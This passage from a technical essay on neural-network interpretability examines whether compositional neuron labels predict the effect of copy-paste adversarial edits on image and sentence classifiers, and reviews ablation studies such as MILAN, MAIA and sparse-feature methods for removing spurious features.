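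The labelled neuron may not account for all of the change. A lead of 0.5 is nearly a tie, with odds of about 1.6 to 1. If the network had started out giving "corridor" 60% and "clean room" 1%, the lead would have been about 4.1. A rise of 10 at all 49 positions would add only 3.4 to the score for "clean room", so in that case either the activation rose by more than 10 or something else helped. The igloo hides part of the corridor, which probably lowers the score for "corridor", and it may switch on other neurons that favour "clean room". We can't tell how close the original decision was without the scores and activations for the two photographs.

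Moving the object is a more interesting test than resizing it, because a neuron's average activation doesn't depend on where in the image it is active. If the object affected the answer only through the labelled neuron, and that neuron fired equally strongly wherever the object was, moving the object would make no difference. If moving it does change the answer, either the object is covering a more important part of the scene or the neuron is responding differently to it in its new surroundings. The second possibility would count against the label, since "cradle" describes only the object.

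The cradle may be less reliable simply because its neuron has the lowest class weight of the four. A rise of 10 over a 3 by 3 block would add only 0.48 to the score for "fire escape", compared with 0.62 for the igloo and "clean room". Three pasted objects are too few to check whether reliability follows the class weight.

### The same edits on other networks

Mu and Andreas also tested the photographs on three other networks trained on Places365. All three classified the original photographs the same way as ResNet-18. Their predictions for the edited photographs were as follows.

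| Edit | ResNet-18 | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue water in a swimming hole | grotto | grotto | grotto | hot spring |
| Igloo in a corridor | clean room | alcove | igloo | corridor |
| Cradle in a street | fire escape | street | cradle | fire escape |
| Laundry machines on a forest path | viaduct | viaduct | viaduct | laundromat |

The answer changed in ten of the twelve trials on the other networks, five times to the class that ResNet-18 gave. Places365 has no scene category called "cradle", so that entry may be a slip in the figure. Mu and Andreas attribute the blue-water result to a bias in the training data and the igloo result to a quirk of one model.

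### A test of causality or a set of examples?

The NeurIPS reviewers of Mu and Andreas's paper interpreted these cases differently. Reviewer 3, who had asked about size and position, took them as a test of causality. Reviewer 4 wanted large-scale measurements and was unsure what to conclude from the section.

Both reviewers have a point. A trained classifier normally gives the same answer every time it receives the same photograph, so a single pair of photographs is enough to show that the edit changed the answer. To that extent, Reviewer 3 is right. But the pair doesn't show that the change went through the labelled neuron. Reviewer 4's summary of the method describes a stricter test, in which the experimenter overlays contrasting features on an image and shows that only the identified neurons respond. Mu and Andreas report no activations for the edited images, so they haven't carried out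 that test.

Reviewer 4's complaint about measurement also stands. The size and position test answered Reviewer 3's question, but it used only the published examples. Mu and Andreas write that they "found it is possible" to construct a working example in the cases they targeted. They don't report a success rate or how many neurons, objects or photographs they tried. Four successes in four attempts would be much better evidence for the labels than four in forty.

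Mu and Andreas present the formulas as an accessible way for end users to produce adversarial examples, but Reviewer 1 pointed out that the paper contains no experiment with end users. Mu and Andreas chose the terms themselves, and they had to add a lot of their own knowledge to get from "ice" to an igloo. If people who had seen only the formulas and class weights could produce working edits at a similar rate, that would be better evidence that the information is in the labels.

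A later paper, *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021), gives more detail about its own copy-paste attacks. For each attack, it shows the six photographs, out of a set of 50, on which the pasted object most raised the network's confidence in the target class. It also gives the average confidence on those six before and after the object was pasted in. These averages overstate the attacks' effect on a typical photograph, but readers can at least see how large the set was and how the six were chosen.

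## Language cases: "nobody", couches and sitting

It can be unclear which concepts an edit has added to a photograph, because the new picture has no annotations. Sentences avoid this problem because a program can check whether a hypothesis contains "nobody", and anyone can then work out whether a formula is true of an edited pair. Mu and Andreas published four sentence edits, each aimed at one neuron in their BiLSTM.

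### What a sentence formula can express

The search covered a little over 4,000 concepts. Most indicated whether a particular word, from the 2,000 most common, appears in the premise or the hypothesis. Others indicated whether a part of speech appears, such as an adverb in the premise.

Four further concepts are true when the word overlap between the two sentences exceeds 0%, 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively. Overlap is the number of different words found in both sentences, divided by the number found in at least one. For example, "5 women sit around a table doing some crafts" has nine different words. "5 women sit around a table" has six, all of which are also in the longer sentence, so the overlap is 6/9, or 67% (ignoring punctuation). This pair satisfies every overlap concept except the 75% one.

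The NEIGHBORS operator finds a word's five nearest neighbours using GloVe, a set of word vectors computed from which words occur near each other in a lot of text. NEIGHBORS(couch) is true if the sentence contains any of the five. Without this operator, the search would have to use up one term of the formula for each piece of furniture. GloVe measures how similarly words are used, so words with opposite meanings can also be neighbours.

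None of these concepts records word order. "A dog chases a cat" and "A cat chases a dog" satisfy the same concepts, and "nobody" counts the same in "nobody is cooking" as in "nobody but the ladies". A formula built from them therefore can't express what it takes for one sentence to follow from another.

Short formulas don't always distinguish one neuron from another either. Seventeen neurons shared the same best one-concept label, which was that the premise contains a singular noun. Only 39% of one-concept labels belonged to a single neuron, compared with 86% of three-concept and 96% of five-concept labels. The four cases below use formulas of up to five concepts.

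### The four edits

The last three columns give each neuron's class weights.

| Neuron | Formula | IoU | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 39 | Hypothesis has "nobody", AND premise has NOT "hair", NOT an adverb, NOT "'s" | 0.465 | −0.117 | −0.053 | 0.047 |
| Unit 133 | Hypothesis has NEIGHBORS(couch) OR "inside" OR "home" OR "indoors" OR "eating" | 0.202 | −0.125 | −0.024 | 0.088 |
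| Unit 15 | Hypothesis has "eating" OR "sitting" OR "sleeping" OR "sits", AND premise has NOT "sits" | 0.239 | −0.083 | −0.059 | 0.086 |
| Unit 941 | Hypothesis has "inside" OR "not" OR "indoors" OR "moving" OR "something" | 0.151 | 0.086 | −0.030 | −0.023 |

Mu and Andreas started from SNLI pairs that the model classified correctly and edited one sentence in each.

| Neuron | Original premise | Original hypothesis | Edit | True answer | Model's answer |
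|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 39 | Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen. | The ladies are cooking. | Hypothesis becomes "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" | entailment → neutral | entailment → contradiction |
| Unit 133 | 5 women sit around a table doing some crafts. | 5 women sit around a table. | Add "near a couch" to the hypothesis | entailment → neutral | entailment → contradiction |
| Unit 15 | A blond woman is holding 2 golf balls while reaching down into a golf hole. | A blond woman is sitting down. | Delete everything after "golf balls" from the premise | contradiction → neutral | contradiction → contradiction |
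| Unit 941 | Two people are sitting in a station. | A couple of people are inside and not standing. | Change "station" to "pool" in the premise | entailment → neutral | entailment → entailment |

For Units 39 and 133, the edit adds words to the hypothesis that should activate the neuron, and the model's answer changes. For Units 15 and 941, the edit changes the premise but keeps the neuron's formula true, and the model's answer stays the same.

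### Adding "nobody" and "couch"

A drop in word overlap could switch off Unit 99, the high-overlap neuron. Such a drop can't explain the "nobody" result, because the two sentences share no words before or after the edit. In the couch case, the overlap falls from 67% to 55%, but it was already below the 75% that Unit 99's formula requires, and the drop doesn't cross any of the other overlap levels.

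Other neurons that respond to "nobody" are harder to rule out. Mu and Andreas list 25 more neurons in an appendix, taken in numerical order to avoid cherry-picking. The formula for one includes "nobody", "not", "no" and "one", along with word overlap. Its three example pairs are all contradictions, with hypotheses such as "the band has no bass player". This neuron may respond to negation in general, and the "nobody" edit would activate it too.

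Changing the edit to "No one but the ladies are cooking" could help separate the two neurons' effects, because it means the same thing but doesn't contain "nobody". If the model still answers contradiction, Unit 39 isn't needed for the error, or its label is too narrow. A return to entailment would support the label. Mu and Andreas don't report trying this.

Unit 39's score also looks odd. IoU can't exceed the number of pairs where the formula is true divided by the number where the neuron fires. Mu and Andreas labelled only neurons that fire on at least 500 of the 10,000 pairs, so an IoU of 0.465 requires the formula to be true of at least 233. "Nobody" would then have to appear in more than 2% of the hypotheses, which seems far too often for that word. The printed formula or its score may be wrong, and anyone repeating the experiment should first count how often the word appears.

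Later work on trigger words gives some idea of how surprising the error is. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) compares "nobody" with a random word, "diners", on entailment pairs. "Nobody" changed predictions to contradiction, while "diners" changed them to neutral and was about half as effective (0.47 against 0.96). In *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), however, "nobody" lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from 91% to 0.06%, and a trigger listed as random, "sisters", lowered it to 0.6%.

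Many words that don't fit the premise will make a model stop answering entailment, so predicting that it will switch to contradiction is more informative than predicting only that its answer will change. In the couch case too, the premise doesn't mention a couch, so the right answer is neutral, and a model that only detected new information should have given that answer.

The couch case still needs a comparison with other objects. If "near a window" also produces contradiction, Unit 133's label gives us no information specific to couches. The formula also implies that "indoors" or "at home" should have a similar effect to "near a couch", and Mu and Andreas don't report testing either. Even choosing "couch" involves some guesswork, because the published definition of NEIGHBORS doesn't specify whether a word counts as one of its own five neighbours. If a word doesn't count, the formula isn't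 true of the edited sentence.

On the other hand, the word "near" probably made the prediction less likely to come true. One of the appendix neurons has the formula "outdoors OR outside OR near OR there OR not", with all the words in the hypothesis, and the model answers entailment for each of its three example pairs. If that formula is right, adding "near" pushed the model towards entailment, and the effect of "couch" had to be strong enough to outweigh that.

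### Changing only the premise

The golf and pool edits are weaker evidence because a model that didn't use the premise would also pass these tests. This is a realistic possibility on SNLI. *MINIMAL* (2021) cites earlier research showing that a model can reach 67% accuracy from the hypothesis alone, compared with about 33% for guessing. It also found that triggers built using only hypotheses worked about as well as triggers built using both sentences. The BiLSTM makes some use of premises, since Unit 99 compares the two sentences, but its answers on these two pairs would stay the same if the premise had little effect on them.

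The edits also don't test the formulas. Unit 941's formula doesn't refer to the premise, and the only condition Unit 15's formula places on the premise is that it not contain "sits", which is true both before and after the edit. The formulas therefore predict that both neurons stay on, but so would many wrong formulas that refer only to the hypothesis. For example, the prediction would be the same if Unit 15 were labeled as responding to "down" in the hypothesis.

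Other neurons could also keep the model's answer to the golf example at contradiction. "Sitting" is the best one-word label for two neurons in the network, and it appears in the formula of Unit 70, which should respond to "nobody" too. A better test would keep the shortened premise and change the hypothesis to "A blond woman is resting". The right answer is still neutral, but the hypothesis no longer contains any of Unit 15's words, so the model should be less likely to answer contradiction.

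#### Two labels that disagree

Another problem with the pool case is that its hypothesis contains "inside", which is in the formulas of both Unit 941 and Unit 133, and the two neurons push in opposite directions. Each unit of activation in Unit 941 raises entailment relative to contradiction by 0.109, while each unit in Unit 133 raises contradiction relative to entailment by 0.213. If both fired equally strongly, together they would raise contradiction relative to entailment by 0.104 per unit of activation.

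Someone who had read only Unit 133's label would therefore have predicted contradiction for both the original and the edited pair, but the model answered entailment both times. Unit 133 may not have fired, in which case its label is wrong for this hypothesis, or other neurons may have outweighed it. We can't tell which without the activations.

The word "not" causes the same difficulty. Three of the 25 neurons in the appendix have "not" in their formulas. The example pairs are all entailments for one, all contradictions for another, and two contradictions and a neutral pair for the third. A person who knows the model's answer can always find a neuron that matches it. To make a real prediction from the labels, the experimenter would have to add up the expected effects of all the labelled neurons, or choose the neuron before running the model.

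#### A premise edit that would test a label

Editing the premise can be informative when a unit's formula connects the two sentences, which makes unit 870 a good candidate. Mu and Andreas describe it as "gender-sensitive", and it fires mainly when the premise contains "man" but not "woman" and the hypothesis doesn't contain "man". Its weight for contradiction is 0.086 higher than its weight for entailment.

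If the premise is "A woman is cooking in a kitchen" and the hypothesis is "A person is cooking", changing "woman" to "man" leaves the correct answer (entailment) and the word overlap unchanged. But according to the label, the change should activate Unit 870 and raise the score for contradiction relative to entailment. If the model ignored the premise, its scores would stay the same. The weights are small enough that the final answer might not change, so the experimenter would need to check the scores.

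### Are the edited pairs really neutral?

SNLI has correct labels only for the original sentence pairs, and Mu and Andreas don't describe asking anyone else to label the edited pairs.

"Nobody but the ladies are cooking" means that the ladies are cooking and no one else is. The premise, "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen", supports the first part but doesn't rule out a fourth cook, so the strict answer is neutral. However, SNLI's premises are photo captions, and someone could reasonably assume that a caption mentions everyone who is cooking, which would make the answer entailment. Contradiction would be hard to defend, so the model is wrong either way. The same goes for the couch example, since nothing in the premise rules one out.

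The two premise edits are easier to dispute because the model keeps its original answer in both. That answer is an error only if the edit changed the correct answer.

- **Golf balls.** A woman holding two golf balls could be sitting down, so neutral is reasonable. But people usually stand to play golf, and someone who imagines a single photograph behind both sentences might still choose contradiction.
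- **Pool.** A pool can be outdoors, which makes "inside" uncertain and the answer neutral. But someone could take "inside" to mean inside the pool and choose entailment.

If those readings are right, the model made no mistake in either case.

The model can answer "contradiction" as predicted whether or not that is the right answer, but the right answer affects how much evidence the prediction provides. If contradiction is the right answer to the golf pair, a good model would give it too, and we don't need Unit 15 to explain it.

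Showing the edited pairs to several people who haven't seen the model's answers could settle the matter, though they may not agree. One example pair in Mu and Andreas's appendix has "unknown" as its true answer, presumably because SNLI's annotators were split. Reviewer 4 of their paper criticised the choice of task, arguing that language inference datasets are less consistent than those for simpler tasks. Mu and Andreas replied that they had chosen it because models were known to learn shallow shortcuts from such data.

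The problem is worse for trigger attacks. The attack in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* turns one hypothesis into "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor", which is ungrammatical, so the right answer is unclear. A person editing by hand can write a grammatical sentence, but writing thousands would take much longer than putting the same word in front of every hypothesis.

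### Later tests on text models

Mu and Andreas report the sentence edits for only one network, but they tried the image edits on four. No published study appears to have repeated the sentence test on a Transformer classifier by labelling its neurons and then building inputs from the labels.

Later attacks on SNLI models don't start from explanations of neurons. *MINIMAL* is the most similar to the copy-paste approach, because it derives its attacks from the trained model without using the training data. It generates "class impressions", artificial inputs that the model strongly associates with one answer, and then searches for words that change the model's answer on them. This shows which words affect the model but not which neurons are responsible, so a successful attack can't confirm or refute a neuron's label.

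The copy-paste method doesn't require a BiLSTM. Many Transformer classifiers also end with a layer of neurons connected directly to the class scores, and the same search could label those neurons with one change. In the BiLSTM, the neurons' activations never fall below zero, but in BERT, a widely used Transformer, they range from −1 to 1. A BERT neuron pushes the scores in opposite directions at −1 and +1. Treating every negative activation as "off" would hide that effect, so each neuron would need one formula for its positive activations and another for its negative ones.

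## Using labels to find spurious features and predict where a model errs

Neuron labels may help someone auditing a classifier find features it shouldn't rely on and predict which inputs it is likely to get wrong. Researchers can check this on whole datasets instead of one edited picture or sentence at a time. But a label only describes what a neuron responds to, and showing that the model would be better without that neuron takes more work.

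### What makes a feature spurious

A feature is spurious for a class if it meets two conditions:

1. In the training data, inputs with the feature belong to the class more often than similar inputs without it.
2. Adding or removing the feature, and changing nothing else, leaves the right answer as it was.

Anyone with annotated data can check the association by counting, but deciding whether the feature affects the right answer requires knowing what the class means.

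A neuron's label and class weight show only that the score for a class rises when the feature appears, so they establish neither condition. In a list of labels and weights, a water neuron with a positive weight for "swimming hole" looks the same as an ice neuron with a positive weight for "clean room". To tell them apart, a person has to know that a swimming hole needs water, while a clean room (a dust-free space for laboratory or factory work) doesn't need ice.

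Strictly speaking, ice is probably not a spurious feature of clean rooms either. Photographs of clean rooms probably don't contain ice, so the training data is unlikely to have linked the two. The igloo error more likely comes from a neuron that responds to both ice and clean rooms, perhaps because both have smooth white surfaces.

The person judging also has to know what the class names refer to. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, made copy-paste examples for a neuron that responds to both animals and vehicles. They pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, and the network classified the image as "amphibian". In ImageNet, the network's training set, that class contains amphibious vehicles, so the answer was nearly right, but they mistook it for an animal class unrelated to the pasted object.

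#### The case of non-blue water

It is harder to judge whether non-blue water is a spurious feature than whether ice is. A swimming hole must have water, and that water is often not blue, but it can be.

Researchers don't agree on a definition that would settle such cases. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) reviews how machine-learning papers use the word "spurious" and finds that very few give a causal definition. Instead, 44% of the papers call a correlation spurious because it doesn't carry over to new data, 36% because it isn't relevant to the task, 28% because using it does harm, and 18% because a person wouldn't use it. (Some papers give more than one reason.)

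Non-blue water is a spurious feature by some of these criteria but not others. It is spurious because the water's colour isn't relevant to whether people can swim there. But if swimming holes elsewhere are also mostly green or brown, the correlation will hold in new photographs. A person might well use the colour to tell a swimming hole from a swimming pool, and in most applications nobody is harmed if the network mistakes a swimming hole for a grotto.

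*SpurLens* (2025), a method for finding misleading cues in models that process images and text, offers a more practical test. It prompts GPT-4 to list things that often appear alongside a class, then keeps only those that pass a filter of four yes-or-no questions. Here are plausible answers for the three features.

| Question | Answer needed | Ice in a clean room | Water in a swimming hole | Non-blue water in a swimming hole |
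|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the feature exist without the class? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it part of the class? | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Does almost every instance of the feature come with the class? | No | No | No | No |
| Does almost every instance of the class have the feature? | No | No | Yes | Perhaps |

The questions correctly exclude water, but they accept ice because none of them covers whether ice appears in pictures of clean rooms. The result for non-blue water depends largely on the last row. If nearly all swimming holes are green or brown, the test doesn't count the colour as a spurious feature, even though a network would be likely to learn such a consistent pattern.

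The two-condition definition gives a clearer answer if we consider the water and its colour separately. Water belongs to the class, but its colour doesn't, because recolouring the water leaves the right answer unchanged. The colour is therefore spurious if, in the training photographs, water that isn't blue is more often part of a swimming hole than blue water is. Mu and Andreas don't report those frequencies.

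*Salient ImageNet* (2021) makes this kind of judgement by majority vote. Paid workers see the images that most activate a neuron, heatmaps of where it fires and a dictionary definition of the class. If most of them say that the neuron responds to a separate object or the background, the researchers treat the feature as spurious. This works for classes of objects, but in scene recognition the background often defines the class. The rule also misses the colour of the water, which is neither a separate object nor the background.

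### Error rates and IoU

Mu and Andreas also tried predicting errors statistically. For each neuron, they measured the whole model's accuracy on the inputs that make the neuron fire, and compared this accuracy with the IoU of the neuron's formula.

The correlation between IoU and accuracy had opposite signs in the two networks. In the image network, with formulas of up to ten concepts, it was 0.31, so the model tended to be more accurate on inputs that activated well-explained neurons. In the sentence network, with formulas of up to three concepts, it was −0.60, so the model tended to be less accurate on such inputs. IoU therefore accounts for about 10% of the variation in accuracy between image neurons and 36% between sentence neurons (the squared correlations).

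Mu and Andreas attribute the opposite signs to their choice of concepts. People consider the image concepts, such as beds, water and staircases, relevant to recognising a scene, so a neuron that closely matches them is probably detecting something useful. The sentence concepts are mostly single words and parts of speech, and a neuron that closely matches those is probably relying on a shortcut. Consistent with this explanation, longer formulas strengthened the image correlation, while the negative correlation for sentences was clearest with short ones.

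Reviewer 1 of the paper objected that the relationship might disappear if the method didn't generate the right explanations. Mu and Andreas agreed, replying that the set of concepts defines what counts as "interpretable", so finding no relationship might only mean that the researcher had chosen the wrong set. They added that both of their correlations were noisy but highly significant. The result is hard to generalise because it may depend on which concepts were chosen. If the sentence concepts had included "everyone mentioned in the hypothesis is also in the premise", a close match might have correlated with higher accuracy.

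The explanation for the sentence network also has a problem. Shortcuts such as "nobody means contradiction" usually work on SNLI's validation pairs, which come from the same source as the training pairs. So we might expect the model to do well when a shortcut neuron fires.

How often a neuron fires could partly explain the negative correlation between IoU and accuracy in the sentence model. A neuron that fires on most sentence pairs can get a high IoU from a formula that is true of nearly every pair, as Unit 473 does, and the model's accuracy on those pairs will be close to its overall accuracy. A neuron that fires rarely is harder to match with a formula, but it may fire mainly on easy pairs. Together, these would produce a negative correlation even if shortcuts played no part. This effect can't occur in the image network, where the threshold makes every neuron active at 0.5% of positions.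 Comparing only sentence neurons that fire about equally often would show how much firing rate matters.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't test any particular label, because the calculation uses the formula's IoU score and not its words. If every formula were replaced with a different one that had the same IoU, the correlation would be the same. An auditor can use it to learn that the model is more likely to be wrong when certain neurons fire, but not to show that their labels are right.

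To test a single label this way, the auditor would have to choose inputs according to the label's wording. Unit 99, for instance, is the high-overlap neuron that favours entailment. Among pairs whose right answer is neutral or contradiction, the model should therefore answer "entailment" more often when the overlap is high than when it is low. Equal error rates would count against the label or the neuron's importance.

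### Deleting neurons that respond to text

A more direct check is ablation, which means setting a neuron's activation to zero and seeing what changes. If a neuron represents a spurious feature, ablating the neuron should correct some of the errors the feature causes.

Hernandez and colleagues tried this with MILAN, a program that describes neurons in ordinary language instead of logical formulas. MILAN starts with the 15 images that activate a neuron most, with the active regions highlighted. It then searches for the description $d$ with the highest value of

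$$\log p(d \mid E) - 0.2 \log p(d)$$

where $E$ is the set of highlighted images. Two models trained on people's descriptions of neurons estimate the probabilities. The second term penalises descriptions that people would use for almost any neuron.

The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes, with 1,000 images each. Half of the training images had the correct class name written in the top-left corner, so the network could learn to rely on the text. Each of the 1,000 test images had a randomly chosen class name, which was usually wrong. Accuracy was 58.8% on these images, compared with 69.9% on images without the misleading text.

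MILAN gave 300 of the 1,024 neurons a description containing "text", "word" or "letter". The researchers first removed each of these neurons separately and measured how much accuracy fell on ordinary validation images. They then removed them one after another without restoring any, starting with those whose separate removal had reduced accuracy least.

Deleting 13 of the text neurons raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points, to 63.7%. That is 49 more correct answers out of 1,000. When the researchers applied the same ordering to all neurons, whatever their descriptions, the gain was less than one point, so the labels helped to find neurons worth deleting.

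The 4.9-point figure is somewhat inflated, because the number 13 comes from looking at the test results. An engineer who had no images with misleading text wouldn't know to stop there. Under the rule that Hernandez and colleagues propose, using only validation data that resembled the training set, the engineer would stop after eight neurons and gain 3.1 points.

The comparison with all neurons isn't perfectly matched either. The least important of 1,024 neurons probably do less than the least important of the 300 text neurons, so deleting them should change less. A stricter control would delete 13 neurons without text labels whose removal had the same effect on validation accuracy. The network could also still use the written names, because 287 text neurons remained.

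### Keeping the neurons that look reliable

In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) selected neurons to keep rather than to delete. Their system, MAIA, uses the vision-language model GPT-4V to run experiments on a neuron. It can collect the images that activate the neuron most, generate or edit others to test a hypothesis, and revise its description of the neuron based on the results.

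The classifier was a ResNet-18 trained on Spawrious, a set of artificial images of four dog breeds. In the training images, each breed tends to appear against a particular background, and in the test images the pairings are different. The researchers first used sparse regression to narrow the 512 last-layer neurons to the 50 most informative. MAIA then kept 22 that it judged to respond to a single breed regardless of the background. The researchers fitted new last-layer weights for those 22 neurons, still using the biased training images.

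| Neurons used | Balanced data needed? | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 512, original network | No | 73.1% |
| 50 chosen by sparse regression | No | 77.9% |
| 22 chosen at random from the 50 | No | 70.5% |
| 22 chosen by sparse regression | No | 75.7% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | No | 83.7% |
| 22 chosen by sparse regression | Yes | 86.5% |

Accuracy rose 10.6 points over the original network, but 4.8 of those points came from cutting the network down to 50 neurons and refitting the weights before MAIA was used. The fairest comparison is with other sets of 22 neurons, where MAIA's selection did 8 points better than sparse regression on the same biased data and about 13 points better than a random selection. Sparse regression did better than MAIA when it had balanced data, in which every breed appears equally often with every background. MAIA's experiments therefore partly made up for the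 lack of balanced data, which an auditor might not have.

The refitting makes this a less direct test than MILAN's, because both the network's weights and its neurons changed. Rott Shaham and colleagues also warn that MAIA needs human supervision to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions based on too few images.

### Newer models and other units

Later studies have mostly moved from single neurons to other internal units. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) studied the attention heads, the parts that move information between regions of an image, in a Transformer-based version of CLIP. They split each head's weight matrix into 64 directions, called singular vectors. They described each direction as a mixture of a few concepts, without running any images through the model.

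The researchers ran their test on Waterbirds, a dataset that places birds on backgrounds that don't match their natural habitats. A language model read the descriptions and picked out the directions related to backgrounds, and the researchers set those directions to zero without retraining. Overall accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.7%, and accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing the same number of directions at random lowered accuracy on that combination to 45.1%, averaged over five runs.

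The random control makes it unlikely that removing arbitrary directions would have helped. Only part of the improvement comes from the more detailed descriptions, though, because an earlier method that labels and removes whole attention heads had already reached 68.0% on the hardest combination, 2.6 points lower.

The same approach had much less effect on unsafe content. Gentile and colleagues removed directions whose descriptions mentioned concepts like nudity and violence, then measured how often the model retrieved safe images in response to unsafe text. The rate rose from 29.3% to 29.5%. A believable label therefore doesn't guarantee that removing the direction will change the model's behaviour much.

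#### Sparse features in language models

Researchers who study language models often use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature will be easier to label than a neuron.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) used such features in a method called SHIFT. They first trained a classifier to infer people's professions from short biographies in which profession and gender were correlated. A person then inspected the features that affected the classifier, kept those that responded to medical or academic terms, and removed those unrelated to profession, such as features that detected "he" or women's names.

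They couldn't do the same with ordinary neurons, because they couldn't tell from the activation patterns what the neurons responded to. For comparison, they used balanced data to find the neurons with the largest effects on gender predictions, then removed them. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) later applied this kind of selection to sparse features, trying between 1 and 200 of them and keeping the number that worked best. Selecting features by their effects can improve a classifier, but it doesn't test any labels, because nobody has to read the labels to do it.

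*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turns the result of SHIFT into a score:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the removal, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias. A score of 1 means the removal closed the whole gap between $A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{oracle}}$. As a rough comparison, MILAN's 13 neurons would score 0.44 if we used accuracy on images without misleading text as $A_{\text{oracle}}$. MAIA's 22 neurons would score 0.79 if we instead used the accuracy obtained with the 22 neurons chosen using balanced data.

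*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the biography test with a more efficient way of finding the relevant features. The researchers identify gender-related features by hand, set them to zero, and evaluate both the original classifier and one retrained on the remaining features. Testing both helps separate the effect of removing the features from the effect of retraining, which MAIA's experiment couldn't do.

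### What removal shows that an edited input does not

Pasting an igloo into a photograph can affect many neurons at once. Removing a neuron does not change the photograph, so any change in the model's answer must come from that neuron's activation, either directly or through later layers.

Setting a last-layer neuron $n$ to zero changes the score for class $c$ by $-w_{n,c}\,a_n$. If the ice neuron has an average activation of 3 on a photograph, setting it to zero lowers the "clean room" score by $0.34 \times 3 = 1.02$. Anyone with Mu and Andreas's network could repeat this for all 365 classes and thousands of unedited photographs, then count how many answers changed and how many of those changes corrected an error.

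*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) defines a model's "spurious score" as the probability it gives to the class associated with a misleading signal after someone adds that signal to an input that lacked it. This score captures all of the model's reliance on the signal, while removing one neuron captures only the part that depends on that neuron. A model can therefore still have a high spurious score after the removal, as MILAN's might with its 287 remaining text neurons.

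However, removing a neuron can't confirm that its label is worded correctly. A neuron labelled "text" might actually respond to any sharp, high-contrast marks in the corner of an image, and deleting it would correct the same errors. Finding out which description is right would require changing the input, for example by replacing the class name with a meaningless pattern of similar contrast.

A drop in accuracy also does not prove that a label was wrong. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show mathematically that, for a type of linear model, removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the feature appears equally often with every class. Removing the feature can also make the model depend more on other spurious features. They found similar effects in non-linear models trained on comments and photographs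 of faces.

Features that combine several meanings cause a related problem. In *FIND* (2020), people read word clouds showing what each feature of a text classifier responded to, and the researchers disabled the features they judged irrelevant. In classifiers that detected abusive language, this disabled 12 of 30 features on average, and gender bias rose on both datasets. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and related to gender, so people had kept them as relevant. When one annotator disabled every feature involving gender words, 18 on average, bias fell on all but one measure. Markosyan, Khachatrian and colleagues found a similar difficulty with Waterbirds. Even with full knowledge of the spurious features, removing them was not straightforward because the networks' representations were entangled.

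A good removal test should therefore also check what stays the same. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. After removing a feature thought to represent spatial relations, the researchers measure accuracy on spatial questions, general questions and a control set of non-spatial relations such as "wears" and "holds". If the label is right, accuracy on the control set should barely change. The equivalent control for MILAN's text neurons would be images without writing, on which deleting the 13 neurons should make little difference.

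## Does the label still hold on the edited input?

A neuron's label is a claim about which inputs activate the neuron. A copy-paste edit tests that claim more directly than removing the neuron does, but on an input unlike those used to produce the label. Photographs of igloos in corridors are rare, so whoever makes the edit must assume that the label generalises (premise 1). That assumption can fail because nobody annotated the concept that matters, because the label describes only the neuron's strongest activations, or because different probing data would have produced a different label. The edit must also add little besides the named concept (premise 2), but pasting in an igloo changes the image in many other ways.

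### How often labels hold on new inputs

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured how well neuron labels predict activations on new sentences. They used labels from an earlier project in which GPT-4 wrote short descriptions, such as "days of the week", for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model. Each description's score is the correlation between the neuron's real activations and GPT-4's guesses based on the description alone. Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of the collection.

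For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and wrote a sentence around each one. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that made the neuron fire, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fit the description. Any activation above zero counted as firing.

On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the inputs that fit its label (a precision of 0.64), and half of the inputs that made it fire fit the label (a recall of 0.50). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 score of zero, so the labels do contain information about their neurons.

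Precision matters most for an edit that adds a concept. With a precision of 0.64, about one such edit in three would fail to switch the neuron on, whatever the class weights. Recall matters more for an edit that removes a concept, because something outside the label may keep the neuron on. Descriptions of a word's form, such as its spelling, had higher precision (0.78) than other descriptions (0.62). This is mildly encouraging for Mu and Andreas's sentence formulas, which mostly check for particular words.

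*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) reports a comparable figure for images, using Mu and Andreas's method with three-concept formulas on the last layer of a ResNet-18. Among images containing something that fit a neuron's formula, the neuron was on somewhere in the matching region in 53% of cases, on average. It was on across only 18% of the total matching area. The images were unedited photographs from the probing dataset itself, so there is little reason to expect better results from a pasted object.

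#### A label that scores well and is wrong half the time

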